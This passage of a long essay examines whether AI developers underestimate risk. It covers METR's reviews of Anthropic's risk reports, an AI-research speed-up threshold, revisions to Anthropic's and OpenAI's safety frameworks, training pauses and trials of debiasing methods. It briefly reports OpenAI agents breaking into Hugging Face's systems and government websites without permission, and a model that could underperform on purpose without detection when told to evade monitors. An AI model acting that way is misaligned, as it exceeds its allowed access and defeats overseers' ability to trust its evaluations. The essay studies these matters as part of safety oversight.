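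A separate problem was that Anthropic had argued only against the possibility of full automation. METR pointed out that AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even if no model had fully replaced the researchers.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the original report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use with no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. The lack of such reports is more persuasive than the absence of sabotage, because a model that could replace researchers would be hard to overlook once many people were using it.

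Anthropic's estimate was therefore probably right, though its published evidence did not justify it. The review is evidence that the company's reasoning was weak, but not that its final estimate was too low.

The review also led to a correction. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections in March and two versions of its review in April. The second version left out the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

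### Higher ratings in August

A developer committed to building advanced AI may still raise its own risk estimates. In its next report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards that it had not previously noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The higher rating doesn't rule out bias, because a biased developer could still raise its estimate by too little when the evidence gets worse.

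In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made small changes in response to the company's comments but did not change any conclusions. A second METR team with much more access reviewed the section on automated research.

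### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing research rather than from extra computing power or some other input. METR calls this an early warning threshold.

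In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

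The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. A central estimate of 1.97 with a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 2.6 would imply a 46 percent chance that the true factor is above 2, if the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic would have given a lower chance, because it suspected its estimate was too high. But a reader who saw only "not yet" could easily have thought a factor above 2 was very unlikely.

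In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast the company's models were improving, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

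Part of the evidence was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate of Anthropic's progress on this score as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

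These figures don't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold uses a different baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate over about a year and a half, whereas the framework uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20 percent above METR's average, a twofold speed-up by METR's measure would be a 1.67-fold speed-up by the framework's. METR noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make the later speed-up look larger.

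The factor of 2 is also easy to confuse with how much faster individual researchers work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which need not contradict the August report. Cotra explains that capabilities depend on both better methods and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally to past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power requires nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find, and she estimates that researchers would now need to work roughly ten times as fast.

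Cotra, who works for METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further than her colleagues and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on November 2. Cotra quotes the company as telling investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

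In another amendment on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Expecting the speed-up is enough under the framework, so the company could say so without agreeing that its July models had crossed the threshold. It had also built newer models since July, which could justify a change of view.

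Of the four explanations for a low estimate, a difference between public statements and private beliefs best fits this episode. The private report acknowledged that the factor might exceed 2, so commitment had not kept its writers from seeing that possibility. An outsider who read only the public wording might have mistaken it for a sincere but biased estimate.

### Which way the errors point

The table groups the faults METR identified by whether they made the risk look lower. It counts the survey's four slanted features as one fault because they all affected the same answers.

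| Review | Fault | Effect on the apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic may have been overconfident that it would notice misaligned reasoning | Lower |
| March 2026 | Alignment tests may have been less sensitive than the argument required | Lower |
| May 2026 | The survey had coarse answer options, suggestive wording, follow-ups only for alarming answers, and a missing answer counted as "no" | Lower |
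| May 2026 | The argument ruled out full automation but not a large speed-up without it | Lower |
| May 2026 | Only 16 people took the survey | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Unclear |
| November 2026 | The public wording left out the chance that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2 | Lower |

A sign test checks whether errors lean in one direction. It leaves out errors with no clear direction and calculates how likely the pattern in the rest would be by chance. If each of the five remaining faults had been equally likely to raise or lower the apparent risk, the probability of all five lowering it would have been 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

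The result depends on how the faults are counted. Counting the survey's four features separately gives eight faults in the same direction and lowers the probability to 0.4 percent, while counting one fault per review gives four and raises it to 6 percent. The faults are also not independent, because they all come from one company and some of the same people may have worked on several reports. An author who habitually writes too confidently could produce all of them.

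A bigger problem is that reviewers look for understated risk. Anthropic's reports argue that risk is low, so a flaw in the argument usually weakens the case for low risk. If Anthropic had exaggerated a danger, METR would have had less reason to object.

Suppose an unbiased developer writes a report with ten errors that understate the risk and ten that overstate it. Reviewers catch half of the errors that understate the risk and one in twenty of those that overstate it. On average they find 5 of the first kind and 0.5 of the second, so about 91 percent of the errors they find understate the risk. If they found five errors, all five would understate the risk 62 percent of the time. On these assumptions, the pattern in the table is close to what one would expect from an unbiased developer.

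In a fairer test, some reviewers would look only for places where the company had overstated the risk. Researchers could also plant equal numbers of overstatements and understatements in a practice report, measure how many of each the reviewers catch, and use those rates to correct the counts from real reports.

### Haste, secrecy and uncertainty

Haste could explain some of the faults. Offering "<50%" as the lowest answer looks more careless than calculating, because it hurt Anthropic's own case. If the company was sure its staff saw little chance of automation, it would have gained from letting them say "<1%". Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers looks more like motivated reasoning, similar to the extra scrutiny that Kunda's readers gave an unwelcome caffeine study. But a busy team might also query answers it found surprising without wanting any particular result.

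Secrecy is a plausible reason for vague public wording. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety framework, said details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the August wording. Competitors would have learned little more from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2", and everyone else would have had a better idea of how close the threshold was.

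The speed of progress was also uncertain, and outsiders were no better at predicting it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's private estimate in August was well above that range and closer to METR's later figure. People less committed to building AI therefore made the larger underestimate, but they also had less information, so the comparison doesn't show that commitment had no effect.

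Commitment could bias a company's estimate of research speed in either direction. The company has a reason to underestimate the speed because faster research brings it nearer to its own safety threshold, but also a reason to overestimate it because faster research impresses investors and recruits. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, company leaders tended to overestimate AI progress slightly. Anthropic's wording in August would be clearer evidence of bias if it had concerned a quantity with no commercial appeal, such as the chance that a safeguard fails.

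METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. These four reviews should have given METR good opportunities to point out any serious underestimate. However, METR knew Anthropic's rating before forming its own, which could have biased its estimate towards Anthropic's. An estimate made before reading the company's report would be more informative.

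Anthropic also volunteered for these reviews. A company that is confident in its risk estimates has more reason to invite outside reviewers than one that suspects they would object. Anthropic's record may therefore be better than that of companies that have not volunteered.

### What reviewers may see and publish

A reviewer can only find errors in what the company provides, and the public only learns about the errors the reviewer is allowed to publish. The terms of METR's reviews have varied. For METR (2026), an unpaid assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 released in September, Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary, but METR approved the final text.

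| METR's work | What it could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of May 2026 | The report, an unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or block the review, but did neither |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
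| Review of October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could redact or block the review, but did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Readers were therefore least able to check the conclusions of the deepest investigation. METR could freely state its main findings about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe in general terms what was missing, but it could not publish its analysis of bottlenecks or its estimates of how quickly the company's methods were improving. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

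Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this kind of arrangement. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it gives evaluators access similar to employees' and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Reviewers who own no shares in a company can still face pressure to go easy on it. In the acceleration assessment, METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Like the forensic experts whose scores favoured the side they thought had hired them, a reviewer who depends on a company's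 cooperation could become too lenient and fail to report some errors that understate the risk.

The company can also limit what reviewers investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but reviewers can't list errors that only the cancelled check would have found.

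### Reviews of other companies

Comparing several developers would help show whether these faults are unique to Anthropic, but reviewers of other developers' reports have mostly asked different questions. In the closest match, a review of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, six outside reviewers found little support for the premise that ordinary workplace oversight prevents severe harm. That gap also made the risk look lower, though these reviewers had the same reason as METR to look for such gaps.

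METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR made this assessment itself instead of checking the companies' own written arguments, so the report gives no count of the companies' errors. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use. The exercise tested a safeguard, which can be faulty whether or not the company underestimates the risk.

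*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' risk estimates are hard to compare because companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. To compare developers, reviewers would need each company to estimate the same risk over the same period and give its reasons. Reviewers could then make their own estimates from the same evidence before seeing the company's answer.

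## Changes to companies' safety thresholds, and pauses

A developer that doesn't want to stop at a safety limit can lower its estimate of the risk or change the limit. AI companies set these limits in safety frameworks, their published rules on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. The companies write these rules themselves and can revise them at any time.

If AI companies behave like the students in Staw's experiment, they will tend to loosen a safety rule as their models approach its limit. The timing of revisions is weak evidence by itself, because models keep improving and almost every revision comes when they are closer to the limits than at the previous revision. It matters more whether companies loosen or tighten the rules that are about to affect them. As with escalation in general, a looser rule doesn't show that anyone sees less danger.

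### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, and the company keeps a public log of changes to it (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December and replaced it in April 2025. The table shows the main changes since then.

| Revision | Earlier rule | New rule | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|---|
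| Anthropic, March 2025 | Thresholds for AI research not split by level | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically speeding up progress, plus a new one for helping state weapons programmes | Had not reached them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for rivals' releases | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones | No model at the "High" level, but models were approaching it in biology by June |
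| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard did not cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Standard does not cover any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Standard took effect that month |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Plans for the company, and stricter recommendations for the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone | Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out the entry-level research threshold |
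| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress into one | AI that doubles progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity | By August, Anthropic privately put the speed-up at just under double |

An insider here is someone with access to the company's systems, such as an employee recruited by a foreign government. The May 2025 change fits the prediction well. Anthropic called the change minor, but the company narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to meet that standard.

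The April 2026 change is less clear. Anthropic's staff later reported a 12-fold speed-up in their own work, so a threshold based on productivity would have been much easier to cross. But Anthropic said it was only clarifying what it had meant, and the earlier wording about AI progress fits that reading better.

Other changes tightened the rules or had no obvious direction. Later in April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, the corresponding threshold had covered AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By July 2026, it covered AI that could replace scarce experts for a well-funded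 team. Replacing experts is harder than helping them, but such a team is smaller than a state programme, so a model might cross either threshold first.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capabilities as ones that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capabilities as ones that create new kinds of risk. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capabilities, and while it develops one with Critical capabilities.

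The April 2025 revision allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

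OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 10 percent. Criminals can already use the rival's model, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI might raise the chance only to 10.2 percent. But if five companies reason this way and each adds 0.2 percentage points, together they add one percentage point, as much as the total risk before the rival's release.

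When OpenAI added the exception, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, though it expected this to change soon. The timing fits the escalation prediction. But because OpenAI set the conditions in advance, the exception is harder to abuse than one written after a rival's release. OpenAI did not rely on the exception when it released its first Critical model in September 2026, and instead argued that its own safeguards were adequate.

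The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI considered that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the risk through other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, so two developers with similar commitments made opposite choices about a similar danger within six months.

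### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks acceptable.

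On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole framework, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting AI models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to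 meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has made separate commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

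This argument depends on how much good Anthropic does by continuing. Suppose all developers together create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, of which Anthropic's models contribute 2 percentage points. If Anthropic stopped, rivals might take more risks without its example and its safety research. Stopping would raise the total to 11 percent if that added 3 points, but lower it to 9 percent if it added only 1. Anthropic's staff have to estimate the value of their own company's work, and people who have committed their careers to it may overrate it. Commitment could therefore bias the decision to continue even if their estimate of the total risk were accurate.

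People disagree about how much the promise ever bound the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. A critic replies on LessWrong that the old policy read as unconditional, which makes the change "massive". Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

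The employee had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the February note about Opus 4.6 did not prompt it. This weakens the case that Anthropic rushed to abandon the rule because a model was about to cross it. But constraint satisfaction theory predicts that beliefs can shift long before a decision, and Anthropic could see a year earlier that its models would eventually reach the limits.

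The July 2026 version sets a much higher threshold for AI research than the one Anthropic was struggling to rule out. AI must now be able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or double the rate of progress, rather than just automate entry-level work. The lower threshold had required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic had already begun writing such reports voluntarily, and the new policy requires regular risk reports whether or not a model crosses a threshold. Dropping the lower threshold therefore removed less protection than the new wording suggests.

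Dropping the promise to pause could matter more. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a dramatic speed-up would have required stronger safeguards before the company could continue training more dangerous models. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the new threshold. Its plan for that case includes ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work and outside review, but not a pause, though the company made explicit in April 2026 that it remains free to pause.

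### Safeguards applied early and work that stopped

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards without being sure its models had crossed the threshold that required them. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and they include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. A company trying to avoid its own rule could have used the uncertainty to argue that the rule didn't apply yet.

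The decision was easier because Anthropic was prepared. It had described its planned safeguards seven months earlier, and later said they had come at a reasonable cost. In 2026 it faced similar uncertainty, but this time it might have been impossible to implement the future safeguards alone, and it changed the policy. The burden of complying may therefore explain the different responses better than any change in how dangerous Anthropic thought its models were.

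OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

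OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

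OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on what "halt" means. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls throughout, which could count as further development. But one could also argue that OpenAI complied, because it had already specified the controls it needed and stopped only the work that lacked them. OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient, so biased judgment at any of these steps could have shortened the delay.

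The evidence for release was mixed. In tests that tried to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the previous model. It also never tried to break into surrounding systems in a test where the older model had tried 56 percent of the time. But OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor. When instructed to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. A company trying to make the model look safe would have had little reason to publicise this.

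In a second pause, which OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run with new controls, some of which were meant to keep risky work off the internet. OpenAI may have overestimated how well those controls worked, though an ordinary engineering mistake could have had the same result. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

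During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions count against a simple prediction that committed companies always press on. But the two training pauses followed embarrassing incidents, including one in which agents accessed government websites without permission, and came while the industry faced public pressure. An earlier decision is less easily explained this way. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that the company's tests had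 missed.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Without a comparison of the two companies' safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was safer than OpenAI or only more confident.

### Learning, competition or bias

A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly designed. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the testing interval to six months. It said the delay had improved the tests and that the longer interval would prevent rushed tests. This explanation would be more convincing if the company could show which results changed its mind, and if it tightened rules about as readily as it loosened them.

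What Anthropic learned only partly explains its February 2026 rewrite. It had found that its tests could not show whether the biological risks were low or high. That is a good reason to replace a threshold that nobody can measure, but not to be less cautious. Anthropic based its case for giving up the promise to pause on what other companies and governments were doing.

Competition explains that part better. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If this is the whole explanation, Anthropic should be willing to restore strict limits once its rivals accept them. Its commitments that depend on what competitors do are a step in that direction, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for collective action.

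Anthropic also still recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone. Its staff would have had little reason to recommend such expensive measures if they had come to believe the danger was small. The rewrite is therefore better evidence of a greater willingness to accept risk than of a lower risk estimate.

Bias would be a more likely explanation if independent experts who saw the same confidential evidence would have kept the old rules. Researchers could show these experts the old and new wording of each rule, without saying which came first, and ask which they would choose and which is stricter. They could also ask companies to record in advance what evidence would justify loosening a rule. A company that later loosened the rule without that evidence would have to explain why.

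OpenAI's next framework will be another test of the escalation prediction. In 2025 the company said it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was about to become the first Critical model. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The prediction would gain support if the new framework dropped the requirement to halt development of Critical models, and lose some if OpenAI kept that requirement and made the documentation binding.

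## Trials of ways to question a judgment from within

AI companies make most of their risk estimates with the staff they already have. Researchers have tested several debiasing practices, which are meant to reduce systematic errors in judgment and which a team can apply to its own estimates. Some trials checked whether judgments improved. Others recorded only whether people became less confident or listed more reasons, which is weaker evidence that a practice works. For example, if a plan has a 70 percent chance of working and a team lowers its estimate from 80 to 60 percent, the estimate is still off by 10 percentage points.

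### Considering the opposite

The simplest practice is to ask why one's first judgment might be wrong. In another version, people ask whether they would have found a study equally convincing if it had reached the opposite result. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the idea in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments measured how evenly people treated evidence, not whether they gave accurate probabilities.

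Anthropic could have applied this practice to its 2026 staff survey by asking whether it would have questioned the five alarming answers if they had been reassuring.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports Hirt and Markman's finding that thinking about any other possible outcome helped about as much as thinking about the exact opposite. The review found only limited evidence that the practice improves doctors' reasoning. In one study, medical students who used a new format for presenting cases considered a wider range of diagnoses and justified their decisions more fully. It remains unclear whether such methods make diagnoses more accurate.

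Trying harder to list objections to one's own judgment can backfire, according to Schwarz et al. (2007). A person who struggles to think of a tenth objection may take the difficulty as a sign that the original judgment was right. Asking for two or three objections may therefore work better than asking for ten. Schwarz et al. also report that making people more accountable for their decisions helps in some cases and harms in others, because extra effort is useful only if people already know a suitable method.

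### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends it partly as a cure for the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are overinvested in a project. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down possible reasons, including any they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. Starting with the project manager, they take turns sharing one reason at a time until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

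Klein cited one study, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, and that Klein misreported the result as a 30 percent improvement in identifying reasons correctly. The medical paper *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* also misreports the 30 percent as a gain in accuracy.

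Later trials mostly measured confidence. In an experiment Collins describes, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

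*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Imagining failure lowered their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups had similar effects, but a study that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

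In the best test, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that had surprised the planners of the real project behind the exercise. Because participants worked in teams, the experiment had only about 17 to 25 independent results, all from one scenario.

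The participants in these trials had no stake in the plans, so the results don't show whether a premortem helps people who are committed to a project. Gandhi (2021) came closer to testing this in *Problems with Premortems*, which reports four studies run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants made their own sports predictions, set health goals or estimated how many anagrams they would solve, and three of the studies paid people for good results.

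Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did them were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things they could not control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results. An AI team could similarly blame an imagined accident on an unusually clever attacker or a reckless rival, without asking whether its own tests were good enough.

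### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a plan regardless of their own opinion of it. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people given a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than those given only an expert's recommendation.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned critic. In a related experiment, people who heard an assigned critic thought of more arguments for their original view, so assigning a critic can strengthen the belief it is meant to challenge. These experiments assessed people's ideas, not the accuracy of their estimates.

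A company can look for sincere disagreement, which it can't order, by asking employees privately what they think and by having someone who already doubts the plan argue against it. At an AI company, that person would still have a job and perhaps shares to protect, which is one reason to consider bringing in outsiders.

### Training people to notice bias

Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single training session could reduce several common biases. Some participants watched an educational video, and others played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The game reduced measured bias by about a third immediately and by about a quarter two or three months later. The video had a smaller effect.

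People may do well on a bias test because they recognise it as one. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge therefore gave 290 graduate students a business case without telling them that it measured bias. The case was modelled on the decision to launch Challenger, and the teaching schedule determined whether students solved it before or after their training. Students who solved it after training were 29 percent less likely to choose the worse option, the one that fitted the hypothesis the case suggested.

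This result is encouraging because the students had to apply the training to a realistic decision about danger. But nobody's career depended on the imaginary project, so the trial does not show that training would have changed the minds of NASA's managers.

### Past projects and internal markets

People often predict how long a task will take by imagining how their plan will unfold. *Backward planning* (2016) identifies this habit as a major cause of optimistic predictions, which can leave out interruptions, delays and competing work. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, recommends reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, finds out how they turned out, and places the new project within the range of their results.

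In 2004, consultants applied the method to a planned tramway in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million. Based on earlier rail projects, the consultants put the middle estimate at £357 million, with a one-in-five chance of more than £400 million. The tramway eventually cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The middle estimate corrected only about an eighth of the promoters' underestimate. One project can't show how accurate the method usually is.

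NASA officials dismissed a comparison of this kind between the Shuttle and earlier uncrewed rockets, although it came closer to the Shuttle's recalculated risk than their own estimate did. People committed to a project can often find a reason why past cases do not apply to it.

A company can also let employees bet on its projects. If a contract pays $1 when a product launches on time and trades at 30 cents, the price implies about a 30 percent chance of an on-time launch. In 2015, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published a study of internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with mean squared error up to 25 percent lower.

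Even so, Google's market was too optimistic about outcomes that would benefit Google. An earlier version of the research found that this optimism was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price had risen. New employees may already have been optimists, or joining may have made them more optimistic. Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias, though the markets' errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

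### A safeguard that might fail

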